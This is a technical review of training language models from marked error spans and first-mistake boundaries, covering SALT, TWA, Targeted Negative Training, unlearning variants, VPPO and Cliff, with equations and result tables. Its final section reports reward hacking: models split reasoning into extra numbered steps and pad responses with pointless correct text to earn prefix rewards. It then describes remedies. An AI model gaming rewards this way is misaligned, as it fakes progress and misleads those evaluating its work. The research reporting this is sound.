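Human edits mark errors more cleanly. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) used notes that a model had drafted from doctor-patient conversations and that doctors and scribes had edited as part of their normal work. Its method, SALT, aligns each draft with the edited note. If an editor changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", SALT applies the unlikelihood loss to "takes", "one" and "daily", and ordinary training to "patient", "aspirin" and the whole edited sentence. Editors changed only about 6% of the tokens in these notes. When Yao and colleagues aligned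 drafts with summaries that people had written from scratch, about 46% of tokens counted as changed, and they had to filter the data before training on it.

With 1,279 training examples, SALT scored 58.4 on word overlap with the edited notes, against 57.8 for ordinary training on the edited notes alone. Its output contained 5% fewer of the words that editors had deleted, but only 1% fewer of the deleted medical concepts. Training on the drafts alone led to 17% fewer of the deleted words, but also 18% fewer of the words that editors had added, because the model had never seen them.

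SALT also beat DPO when Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same data with each method. They attribute this to DPO penalizing the entire draft, most of which the editor had kept. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), which applies SALT to synthetic edits of clinical summaries, similarly argues that DPO tends to reward many tokens in the preferred summary while penalizing the same tokens in the other. The two effects cancel exactly only for tokens before the first edit. But part of SALT's lead may come from its ordinary training on the edited notes, since that alone matched or slightly beat DPO on word overlap.

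Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from an edit whether the editor fixed a mistake or just preferred another wording. Penalizing the deleted words treats both cases the same.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, used corrections to weight tokens rather than to mask them. Annotators corrected the invented details in about 1,400 responses to questions about images, changing 2.65 segments on average in responses of about 64 words. Each original and its correction form a DPO pair, but the log-probability of each response becomes a weighted average:

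$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \in \text{unchanged}} \log p_t + \gamma \sum_{t \in \text{corrected}} \log p_t\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ is 5 and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones. A token in a corrected segment therefore gets five times the coefficient of a token outside it.

Human reviewers found invented details in 74.7% of the original model's responses, compared with 57.5% after plain DPO on the corrected pairs and 55.5% after DPO with the weights. Both trained models had also trained on ordinary questions about images, which by itself lowered the rate to 65.1%. The test had 146 responses, so the 2-point gain from the weights is three responses. The weights add less when the two responses in a pair differ only where one is wrong, because the difference between them already largely locates the error.

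### Training with Annotations

None of these methods accounts for the fact that even a correctly marked span can contain tokens that should keep their probability. Training with Annotations (TWA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced and then presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, does. It trains on a translation and its marked error spans as follows:

1. Split the translation into tokens and find the tokens that belong to each error span.
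2. Give each error span $s$ a negative weight $w_s$ according to its severity, so that a major error counts for more than a minor one.
3. Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the span to get the probability of the whole span, $P_s = \prod_{t \in s} p_t$, and apply the loss $-|w_s| \log(1 - P_s)$.
4. Apply ordinary training to the tokens before the first error.
5. Ignore the unmarked tokens after the first error.

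With $t_1$ for the position where the first error begins, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TWA}} = -\sum_{t < t_1} \log p_t \;-\; \sum_{s} |w_s| \log(1 - P_s)$$

The third step applies an unlikelihood loss to the span as a unit. Suppose a translator marks "disguise" as wrong, and the model writes it as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". The model went wrong at "dis". After that, "guise" is a sensible way to finish the word, and the model will need to finish it that way in texts where "disguise" is correct. Penalizing both tokens would make the model worse at spelling.

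How much of the penalty each token gets follows from the slope of the loss. For a token in the span, the push on its logit is

$$|w_s|\,\frac{P_s}{1-P_s}\,(1-p_t)$$

If the model gave "dis" a probability of 0.3 and gave "guise" a probability of 0.95 after "dis", the span has a probability of 0.285. The table compares the pushes in this case for a severity weight of 1.

| Loss | Push on "dis" | Push on "guise" |
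|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood on each token | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Unlikelihood on the span | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Negative likelihood on the span | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Applying the unlikelihood loss to each token separately puts about three quarters of the push on "guise", the wrong piece of the word, while the span loss puts 93% of it on "dis". The span loss can also reach its minimum without lowering the probability of "guise", because the span has zero probability if any one of its tokens does.

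The negative likelihood loss divides its push between the tokens in the same proportion as the span loss. But as "dis" becomes less likely, the negative likelihood loss pushes harder on it, while the push from the span loss fades. This difference may be why TWA could train on a large fixed set of marks, even though Berger and colleagues found that fixed marks stopped helping.

Within a marked span, the span loss thus pushes hardest on the tokens the model was least sure of. That works for "disguise" because the model was unsure at the point where it went wrong. It works less well if someone marks the phrase "very cold" because the weather was very hot. If the model gave "very" a probability of 0.4 and "cold" 0.9, "very" gets 86% of the push, although only "cold" is wrong. This sort of mistake is more likely in longer spans.

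### What each part of the method contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested TWA on two translation models with 602 million parameters each, one for English to German and one for Chinese to English. They trained the models on about 28,000 and 31,000 annotated translations from other systems. The main measure was MetricX, a model that scores how bad the errors in a translation are, so lower is better. For English to German, they added the parts of the method one at a time:

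| Training | MetricX | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 4.203 | |
| Ordinary training on every token | 3.573 | 0.630 |
| Skip the tokens in error spans | 3.488 | 0.085 |
| Penalize the error spans | 3.325 | 0.163 |
| Ignore unmarked tokens after the first error | 2.944 | 0.381 |

Penalizing the error spans accounts for about a quarter of the improvement over ordinary training. About 60% comes from ignoring the tokens after an error, which penalizes nothing but stops the model from learning to imitate text that follows a mistake. Such text may be fine word by word and still be a poor example to copy, because it continues a translation that has already gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues added the parts in only one order, and the shares might differ in another. Still, much of the benefit of the marks here came from better choosing what to reinforce.

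In the comparison that also used human reference translations, TWA scored 2.882 for English to German, better than the whole-translation penalty (3.158) and DPO (3.56). But the whole-translation penalty was also much weaker, which may explain some of its gap with TWA. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the factor $P/(1-P)$ is about 1.9 for a four-token span, more than a hundred times its value for a 39-token translation.

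Discarding the flawed translations is a stronger baseline, scoring only about 0.07 worse than TWA. It requires knowing only whether each translation has an error, but it depends on having enough error-free translations left.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the span loss with negative likelihood on the same spans, the score was 3.477, worse than any version with the span loss and about the same as skipping the error tokens. The form of the penalty therefore mattered, as well as which words were marked. The losses also differ in where the removed probability ends up.

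For Chinese-to-English translation, penalizing only the error spans rather than the whole translation brought no such gain. Zhang and colleagues report that TWA also did better than filtered training and DPO on this pair, but the choice among the other methods mattered much less than for English to German. The evidence for the span penalty therefore comes mainly from English to German. MetricX was also trained partly on expert error annotations of the same kind, so its scores could favor a model trained on them.

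### Beyond translation

By 2026, developers had applied the idea to other tasks, though with different losses. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe images without mentioning objects that aren't there. They first built a table recording which of 160 kinds of object appear in each of 5,000 images. During training, a program splits each description into clauses and looks up the objects in the table. Every token in a clause gets a negative advantage if the clause names an invented object, and a positive one if it names only real objects. The lookup takes little enough compute to run on rollouts, so the marks stay current as the model changes.

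They compared this with GRPO, which gives one advantage to the whole description. Their score combines how rarely a model invents objects with how many of the real ones it mentions. On one set of images, the model scored 73.2 before training, 66.5 after GRPO and 79.6 after training by clause. GRPO lowered the score because the model learned to avoid inventing objects by mentioning fewer objects overall, as one would expect when correct clauses share the penalty for a wrong one. Both methods used the same object labels, but training by clause also dropped GRPO's comparison between responses in a group, so the location of the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Clauses are also coarse spans, so a real object mentioned in the same clause as an invented one still gets the penalty.

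*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) uses long answers to questions about documents. Annotators marked the passages they disliked, about 4.7 per answer, and explained why. The model that wrote the answer then rewrote those passages one at a time, and each rewrite produced a training pair whose two responses differed mainly in one passage. The marks determine where the paired responses differ, but they don't directly select tokens to penalize.

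In comparisons by human judges, the resulting model had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary preferences between two answers. With that gap, the higher-rated model is expected to win about 73% of the time. The rewrites yielded more pairs, but the rating was still 1620 when both models were trained on the same number. The judges made only 263 comparisons across seven models, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

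When CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on the pairs with one rewritten passage, the model could degenerate badly. They got their best results with a different preference loss designed for such pairs. So locating the error precisely doesn't guarantee that only the error is penalized if the loss still covers the entire response.

### What the marks cost

The time that marking saves or adds depends on what the annotators would otherwise be doing. Kreutzer and colleagues found that marking took about a fifth of the time of correcting and became the more efficient way to improve the model after about five and a half hours of annotation. When participants could choose between the two for each sentence, they marked 62% of the time, although most said afterwards that they preferred correcting. In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, marking two answers and then choosing the better one took 455 seconds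 on average, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing alone, because the annotators had to read both answers closely in either case.

Only a few tasks already have error marks, so that no one has to make them specially for training. Zhang and colleagues used annotations from yearly competitions between translation systems, where experts had marked errors to evaluate the systems. The edits in SALT were a by-product of doctors finishing their notes.

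Paid annotators don't reliably agree on where the errors are, either. In *Correct Me If You Can*, agreement between annotators on how much of a sentence was wrong was 0.20 when they marked errors and 0.54 when they corrected them, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the same person marked the same sentence again, agreement was only 0.52. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares the error spans that different people marked in the same translations, using F1, a score that penalizes both missing and extra marks. Agreement between people reached at most 0.51 out of 1, and agreement between people and language models was lower.

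Some of this disagreement is harmless. CH-Wang and colleagues found almost no agreement on exact spans, but they had not asked annotators to mark everything, and one annotator might well agree with a mark that another had made. Missed errors matter more for TWA, which treats every unmarked token before the first marked error as an example to imitate. If an annotator overlooks the first error in a translation, TWA trains the model to imitate that error.

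Using a model instead of human annotators to mark errors saves the annotators' time but can take a lot of computing. *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (2026) trains a model to find translation errors using model-generated marks. Training all the models in that study used 48 high-end graphics processors almost continuously for ten weeks, and about 70% of that time was spent generating samples to produce the marks.

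## Where the removed probability goes

The probabilities at a position add up to 1, so when training lowers the probability of a bad token, other tokens gain what it loses. Marking exactly the right token doesn't determine which others gain. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, "Sydney" 0.3, "Melbourne" 0.1, and thousands of other tokens the remaining 0.1 between them. If an annotator marks "Sydney", the negative likelihood and unlikelihood losses at this position depend only on the probability of "Sydney". Moving its 0.3 to "Canberra", to "Melbourne" or to a question mark lowers either loss by the same amount. The span loss in Training with Annotations depends only on the probability of the span, so it doesn't determine where the removed probability goes either.

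Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi raised this problem and proposed Targeted Negative Training, which sets in advance what every token's probability should be once the bad token is removed.

### What happens without a target

A penalty raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely alternative gets the largest increase, as *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves. Negative likelihood and unlikelihood change the logits at the marked position in the same direction and differ only in the size of the change, because both depend only on the probability of the penalized token.

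The table shows the example over three steps of negative likelihood with a learning rate of 1, as if training could adjust the logits at this position directly.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After one step | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| After three steps | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

"Canberra" gains more probability than "Sydney" loses. In the third step, "Canberra" gains 0.085, and only 0.026 of that comes from "Sydney". The rest comes from "Melbourne" and the other tokens, which nobody marked. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it gets worse the less likely the penalized token already is. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simple classifier, so it isn't specific to language models.

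Squeezing helps here because "Canberra" is right. If the starting probabilities of "Canberra" and "Melbourne" had been swapped, the same three steps would have made the model answer "Melbourne" 94% of the time. Squeezing can also do harm when there are several good ways to continue. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that negative feedback on a reasoning model raises the probability of the dominant path and barely raises that of valid but less likely ones. The effect is milder when several alternatives are about equally likely, because they then share most of the removed probability.

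In a real model, updates at other positions make the outcome harder to predict. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured this in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes the responses and a teacher model's probabilities determine each token's advantage. When an update covered a single position, the probability of the token there almost always moved in the direction of its advantage. In normal training it did so only about half the time. In one batch, a single end-of-response token with a very large negative advantage accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 positions had on one another.

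### A target for every position

Targeted Negative Training looks for the smallest change that removes the bad token. It measures the size of a change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$, which is zero when the distributions $q$ and $p$ are the same. Let $p^o_t$ be the original model's distribution over the next token at position $t$, and $N_t$ the set of tokens marked as bad there. The target is

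$$p^{\text{new}}_t = \underset{q:\; q(v)=0 \text{ for } v \in N_t}{\arg\min}\; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^o_t)$$

This is the information projection of the original distribution onto the distributions that never produce a marked token. It has a simple solution:

$$p^{\text{new}}_t(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \in N_t \\[4pt] \dfrac{p^o_t(v)}{1 - p^o_t(N_t)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The probabilities of the bad tokens are set to zero, and the rest are scaled up so that they add up to 1 again. In the example, the rest add up to 0.7, so dividing by 0.7 raises "Canberra" from 0.5 to 0.714, "Melbourne" from 0.1 to 0.143, and the other tokens together from 0.1 to 0.143.

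To see why this is the smallest change, note that the original probability of every permitted token is 0.7 times its target. For any distribution $q$ that avoids "Sydney", it follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^o) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^{\text{new}}) + \log\frac{1}{0.7}$$

The first term on the right is zero only if $q$ is the target, and the divergence is then 0.36. The divergence would be 0.69 if $q$ put all its probability on "Canberra", and 2.30 if it put it all on "Melbourne". The unlikelihood loss on "Sydney" is zero in all three cases.

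Training then takes four steps:

1. The original model writes responses, and an error locator marks the bad tokens.
2. The original model and the model in training both process each response, which gives their full distributions at every position.
3. At a marked position, the target is the original distribution without the bad token, rescaled. At an unmarked position, it is the original distribution unchanged.
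4. Training minimizes the distance between the model and the target at every position.

With $\pi_{\theta,t}$ for the current model's distribution at position $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TNT}} = \alpha \sum_{t\ \text{marked}} D_n\big(p^{\text{new}}_t, \pi_{\theta,t}\big) + \sum_{t\ \text{unmarked}} D_p\big(p^{o}_t, \pi_{\theta,t}\big)$$

where $D_n$ and $D_p$ are KL divergences in one direction or the other and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the negative part. Harmless tokens therefore get an explicit safeguard. If the penalty on "Sydney" spills over and makes "capital" less likely, the second sum goes up.

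With $D_n = \mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{new}}_t \,\|\, \pi_{\theta,t})$, the targeted loss gives the same first push at the marked position as the unlikelihood loss, lowering the logit of "Sydney" by 0.3 and raising that of "Canberra" by 0.214. Once the probability of "Canberra" passes 0.714, the targeted loss pushes it back down, while the unlikelihood loss keeps pushing it up as long as "Sydney" has any probability.

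The target also doesn't change the probabilities of openings, because Targeted Negative Training only changes the distribution at the marked token. Conditioning the whole text on avoiding "Sydney" would make openings that often lead to "Sydney" less likely. The drawback is that the target doesn't teach the model which of the remaining tokens is correct. "Canberra" stays five times as likely as "Melbourne", and if the original model had given "Melbourne" the higher probability, the target would too.

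### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the direction matters. The forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, weights each token by its target probability. The bad token's weight is zero, so any probability left on it raises the loss only because it leaves less for the permitted tokens. The reverse version, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p^{\text{new}})$, weights each token by its current probability, so it penalizes the bad token directly. This version would be infinite if the bad token's target were exactly zero, so Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi add a millionth to every target probability and rescale.

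Suppose the model still gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.05 and has the other tokens in the right proportions. The forward divergence is then 0.05 and the reverse about 0.49. Reverse KL should therefore remove errors more thoroughly, while forward KL should change everything else less, and the results roughly matched this. With forward KL on all tokens, the model changed least, but its unwanted output stopped falling at some level. Reverse KL on the marked tokens, with a large $\alpha$, could reduce it further.

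### Tests on small models

The 2024 experiments tested T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on summarizing news articles and replying to online comments. Of its summaries, 21% contained a hallucination, defined as a name or other entity that an automatic check couldn't find in the article. A classifier found toxic language in 8.2% of its replies. The experiments used the same check and classifier to mark the training data and to measure the results, so the measured reductions cover only errors that these tools could detect.

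Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi compared the losses at settings that cut hallucinations or toxicity by at least 75%. BLEU measures how closely the new outputs match the original model's, and identical outputs score 100. The last two columns count words repeated several times in a row and stray question marks mid-sentence.

| Task | Loss on marked tokens | Loss on unmarked tokens | BLEU | Repeats | Stray "??" |
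|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Original model | | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| | Negative likelihood | Ordinary training | 32.8 | 1,297 | 92 |
| | Unlikelihood | Ordinary training | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| | Targeted, reverse KL | Ordinary training | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |
| Replies | Original model | | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| | Negative likelihood | Ordinary training | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
| | Unlikelihood | Ordinary training | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
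| | Targeted, forward KL | Ordinary training | 33.8 | 36 | 1 |
| | Targeted, forward KL | Forward KL | 61.1 | 33 | 3 |
| | Targeted, reverse KL | Forward KL | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |

The removed probability went to tokens nobody wanted. In one summary, the model trained with negative likelihood wrote that Aer Lingus would stop flying to "the the the the". Asked to avoid a toxic word in "I'm sorry, but I'm not a troll", the model trained with unlikelihood replaced "troll" with "?? inbot", while a targeted model wrote "joker". The squeezing effect at a single position doesn't explain such replacements well, because "??" was hardly the most likely alternative to "troll". Updates at many positions probably add up in the shared parameters and cause these replacements.

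Replacing unlikelihood with a targeted loss on the marked tokens alone cut the stray question marks from 1,122 to 1, but BLEU was slightly lower, at 33.8 compared with 37.1. BLEU rose to about 60 only when the loss also trained the model to match a full distribution at the unmarked tokens. The comparison isn't perfectly clean because $\alpha$ differed between some of the runs, but most of the similarity measured by BLEU seems to come from how the loss treats unmarked tokens, and most of the fluency from where it moves the probability taken from marked ones.

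The summaries are weaker evidence. The targeted loss produced fewer disfluencies than unlikelihood but was no closer to the original outputs.

The method works best on text the model would write itself, because it holds the model to its original behavior only at positions in the training texts. When the marked texts were comments written by people instead of the model's own replies, a score for the overall trade-off between similarity and reduced toxicity fell from 73.9 to 41.9 for the targeted losses, and from 32.9 to 7.4 for the others.

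A larger model was harder to change. On a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM 2, the targeted losses gave a better trade-off than the older losses until they had removed about half of the hallucinations, and then stalled. The older losses removed more but caused many more disfluencies. Training also needs an extra pass through the original model at every step. Similar bad words that nobody marked can become more common.

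### Later tests on larger models

Most later work on this idea comes from machine unlearning, in which developers try to remove memorized material, such as private or copyrighted text, from a trained model. The loss in these studies often covers a whole text, so they test the target distribution more than the choice of tokens.

In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used almost the same target on four code models of about 7 billion parameters. The older methods they tried first, including negative likelihood and DPO, removed about 90% of the code the models were supposed to forget, but the models also lost more than 60% of their general coding ability. Some produced little except line breaks. Setting the unwanted token's probability to zero and rescaling the rest preserved much more of this ability at the same level of forgetting, on all four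 models.

After removing the unwanted token from the target, Jiang and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens needed to make up at least 80% of the remaining probability. In the example, this would leave "Canberra" at 0.833 and "Melbourne" at 0.167, and remove the thousands of unlikely tokens whose probabilities plain rescaling would also raise. Results were worst without this trimming. They also tried giving the unwanted token a negative target value to push its probability down harder, but the models collapsed.

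Their target comes from the original model and never changes. When they recomputed it from the current model during training, the output tended to collapse to the most frequent token. The algebra suggests why. Yang (2025), in *CE-U*, proposes a loss with just such a moving target and gives its slope for the logit of another token $k$ as $p_k$ minus the target for $k$. If $p$ is the current probability of the bad token, that target is $p_k/(1-p)$, so

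$$p_k - \frac{p_k}{1-p} = -\frac{p\,p_k}{1-p}$$

This is exactly the gradient of the unlikelihood loss. Each step increases the most likely alternative's share of the probability among the alternatives, and the next target includes that increase. Updating the target at each step therefore allows the squeezing that a fixed target prevents.

In Yang's hardest test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to forget a tenth of what it had learned about 200 invented authors. The score for its remaining knowledge fell from 0.55 after one pass through the data to 0.06 after two and 0.002 after four. The moving target may not be the only cause of this drop, because Yang's loss has no term to protect other text.

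Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, found instead that targets from the current model work better than fixed ones. They set the bad token's target to $1/|V|$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, rather than to zero, and keep the other tokens' probabilities in proportion to one another. Their comparison also included a term that held the model to its original predictions on text it should remember, which may have limited the drift that Jiang and colleagues saw without such a term. *DETER* (2026), which suppresses unwanted knowledge during pretraining, includes a loss with the same $1/|V|$ target and a simpler rule that stops penalizing a token once its probability falls below $1/|V|$.

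### Should the rest stay in proportion?

Keeping the other tokens in proportion is the wrong goal for some purposes. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, point out that probability taken from a token can move to a close synonym, so the model still reveals what it should have forgotten. They raise this objection to negative likelihood, but it also applies to a rescaled target. Their method pulls the logits of the 5,000 most likely tokens toward a common value, so that no alternative stands out. It does this only at the first three tokens of each marked span and, like Targeted Negative Training, trains the model to keep its original distribution at unmarked tokens.

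A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to forget some of the invented authors scored 0.624 on general performance, almost the same as the 0.627 scored by a model never trained on the material. Zhai and colleagues didn't compare flattening with a rescaled target. They found that performance collapsed when they lowered the probability of only the most likely token, which they attribute to synonyms. But the loss in that test covered the whole response, including grammar, which seems a simpler explanation.

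Flattening makes sense if the model should end up not knowing the answer, but not if it should give a better one. In the example, it would lower the probability of "Canberra" toward that of "Melbourne". *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly argues that rewarding uncertainty in general penalizes correct tokens for being too probable and can promote implausible ones.

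Neither approach helps when the model gives the right answer very little probability. If "Canberra" had started at 0.001, removing "Sydney" and rescaling would raise it only to 0.0014. In distillation, a teacher model can supply a better target. Zhang, Liao and colleagues train the student toward the teacher's full distribution wherever the student gives too little probability to the teacher's high-probability tokens. This raised average math scores by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points across three model sizes, compared with scoring only the token the student wrote.

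## Cutting a failed response at its first mistake

Marking every error separately suits translations, where one wrong word usually leaves the rest of the text usable. The steps of a math solution build on one another, so it is unclear how to grade correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Several methods from 2026 avoid this problem by looking only for the first mistake in a failed response. They cut the response there and treat the valid prefix and the suffix differently.

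### Why one boundary can be enough

A process reward model can be used in reinforcement learning by rewarding the model being trained for high step scores, but Liu and colleagues object that the right score for a step is rarely well defined. A step can be correct but useless, or clumsy but on the way to the answer. The position of the first wrong step is a more objective target, and test sets such as ProcessBench measure how often a process reward model finds it. When Liu and colleagues mixed the average step score into the reward, all three models they trained scored 1.4 to 3.1 points lower than with plain GRPO. But that version also gave every token in a response the same advantage, so noisy scores may not be the only cause.

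*CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that grading the steps after a mistake yields little, because those steps start from a false premise. It compares this to formal logic, where "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, but concedes that the comparison isn't a proof. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical reason. A failed solution can't become correct until its first mistake is fixed, and fixing it often removes the mistakes that followed from it.

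A failed response often has a long stretch worth keeping before its first mistake. Yang and colleagues found that, in failed attempts at hard problems, more than 60% of first mistakes came after the fiftieth step.

### Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization

Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), from Liu and colleagues, changes GRPO as follows:

1. A prompt asks the model to number its steps.
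2. If the final answer is wrong, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters scores each step. The first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first mistake. The threshold is high because this scorer tends to be generous.
3. Each token gets a value $a_{i,t}$, which is 1 in a correct response, $\alpha = 0.5$ in the rewarded part of a valid prefix, and 0 everywhere else.
4. Training subtracts the group's average from each value.

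For token $t$ of response $i$, in a group of $G$ responses with lengths $T_j$, the advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = a_{i,t} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{s=1}^{T_j} a_{j,s}$$

Unlike GRPO, VPPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which can be tiny when partial rewards bring the responses' averages close together.

A valid prefix gets a positive advantage only when the group's average is below 0.5. On an easy question, where most responses are right, VPPO still penalizes the prefix, though less than the suffix. Liu and colleagues replaced these negative advantages with zero for the most capable of their three models, which raised its average score from 44.0 to 44.8. The two weaker models scored 0.7 and 0.8 points higher with the penalties kept. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models write better prefixes, which deserve more protection.

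If every response in a group is wrong, GRPO provides no learning signal, but VPPO still reinforces the valid prefixes. Liu and colleagues prove how much this could help in a simple case, a chain of $H$ two-way choices with only one correct path. If only a correct final answer is rewarded, the model needs at least on the order of $2^H/H$ samples to learn the path, because it must guess every step correctly before it gets any reward. With a reward for the valid prefix, it can learn one step at a time, and the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to $H$. The proof assumes that the first mistake is always located correctly and that every step before it is on the correct path.

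The gains in practice were much smaller. The table shows average scores on eight math tests.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without the division | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

GRPO without the division by the standard deviation is the closer comparison, and VPPO's treatment of the prefix adds 1.0 to 1.5 points over it. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of the gain over plain GRPO comes from one test, on which the score rose from 5.4 to 12.9. But all three models scored higher with VPPO, which also raised the share of questions that a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts by 2.5 to 6.6 points on two years of AIME problems. Scoring the reasoning steps made each training step only about 10% slower.

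### Cliff

Cliff, the method from Han and colleagues, uses a general-purpose language model, the teacher, to locate mistakes. The teacher first solves the question itself, and an automatic checker tests its answer. If the answer is wrong, Cliff uses plain GRPO for that question, which happens mostly with weaker teachers. If the answer is correct, the teacher compares each response with its own solution and identifies the first sentence that contains a real mistake. When Han and colleagues gave the teachers a correct solution, the teachers placed the first mistake, on average, one to four sentences away from where human experts did.

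Let $A_{\text{cor}}$ and $A_{\text{inc}}$ be the advantages that GRPO would give to correct and incorrect responses in the group. Cliff replaces them with three values:

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A_{\text{cor}} - b & \text{response } i \text{ is correct} \\ \lambda A_{\text{cor}} - b & \text{response } i \text{ is wrong, } t \text{ is before the mistake} \\ A_{\text{inc}} - b & \text{response } i \text{ is wrong, } t \text{ is at or after the mistake} \end{cases}$$

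The constant $\lambda$ sets the reward for a valid prefix, and the offset $b$ makes the advantages average zero over all the tokens in the group. Han and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 in their main experiments, so a valid prefix gets an advantage of $-b$. Since $b$ was usually around 0.05, in practice Cliff penalizes the prefix only slightly and doesn't reward it.

To compare the methods, suppose a group has eight responses of equal length, and each wrong one makes its first mistake exactly halfway through. If VPPO rewards the whole valid prefix, the advantages are:

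| Correct responses | Method | Correct response | Before the mistake | From the mistake on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | GRPO, Cliff | | 0 | 0 |
| | VPPO | | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 of 8 | GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | VPPO | +0.56 | +0.06 | −0.44 |
| | Cliff | +1.52 | −0.22 | −0.79 |
| 6 of 8 | GRPO | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| | VPPO | +0.19 | −0.31 | −0.81 |
| | Cliff | +0.36 | −0.22 | −1.95 |

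VPPO's numbers are smaller partly because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With two correct responses, Cliff's average penalty on a wrong response is −0.51, close to GRPO's −0.58. But most of the penalty falls after the mistake, so a harmless token in the suffix gets a larger penalty than under GRPO.

Han and colleagues trained two student models with about 4 billion parameters each on math and on programming. They also ran a control in which the teacher judged only whole responses, and every token in a response got the same advantage. The table shows average scores with the strongest of three teachers.

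| Student and task | GRPO | Teacher judges whole responses | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, math | 61.68 | 62.37 | 65.66 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 24.20 | 24.83 | 25.96 |
| Phi-4-mini, math | 49.78 | 49.86 | 51.73 |
| Phi-4-mini, programming | 21.72 | 24.94 | 24.93 |

In math, Cliff beat the control by 1.0 to 3.4 points across the two students and three teachers, which shows that adding a judge alone would not have helped as much. In programming, the lead was between 0 and 1.2 points. For Phi-4-mini with the strongest teacher, the whole programming improvement over GRPO came from the teacher's verdicts, and locating the mistake added nothing.

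Han and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The Qwen3-4B student scored 58.17 in math, compared with 64.62 for Cliff. A teacher signal at every token isn't necessarily better than a single boundary, although the distilled model was trained without the reward for correct answers.

### How models exploit a rewarded prefix

Liu and colleagues first rewarded the entire valid prefix, and the model began splitting its work into more and more steps. Suppose one long step contains four correct lines followed by an error. The valid prefix ends before that step, so none of the four lines earns a reward. If the model numbers each line separately, the valid prefix includes those four lines and they earn a reward, although the math is no better. On one exercise about the inverse of a function, a model trained this way used 26 numbered steps, two of which restated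 the same given fact, while a model trained with the remedy described below used four steps.

The remedy is to withhold the reward from the last tokens before the mistake, where the extra small steps would mostly end up. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score was 34.4 when the whole prefix was rewarded, 34.9 when the last 200 tokens went unrewarded, and 34.5 when the number of unrewarded tokens was a tenth of the response's length. Withholding the reward from as many tokens as there are in the question gave 35.4, the figure reported for VPPO. Liu and colleagues chose the question's length because it worked best, and they don't expect it to be best everywhere. The method still depends on the model numbering its steps.

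The parameter $\alpha$ sets the size of the reward. VPPO's scores were almost the same with $\alpha$ at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but at 0.9 the average dropped to 33.0, below plain GRPO. At 0.9, a wrong response with a long valid prefix earns nearly as much reward as a right one.

In Cliff, the problem is length. With a large $\lambda$, a model can collect more reward by writing more correct but pointless text before it reaches the difficult part. Han and colleagues measured this on the Qwen3-4B student in math:

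| Training | Average score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.68 | 1,279 |
| Cliff, $\lambda = 0$ | 65.66 | 1,506 |
| Cliff, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 64.67 | 1,481 |
| Cliff, $\lambda = 1$ | 63.98 | 1,959 |

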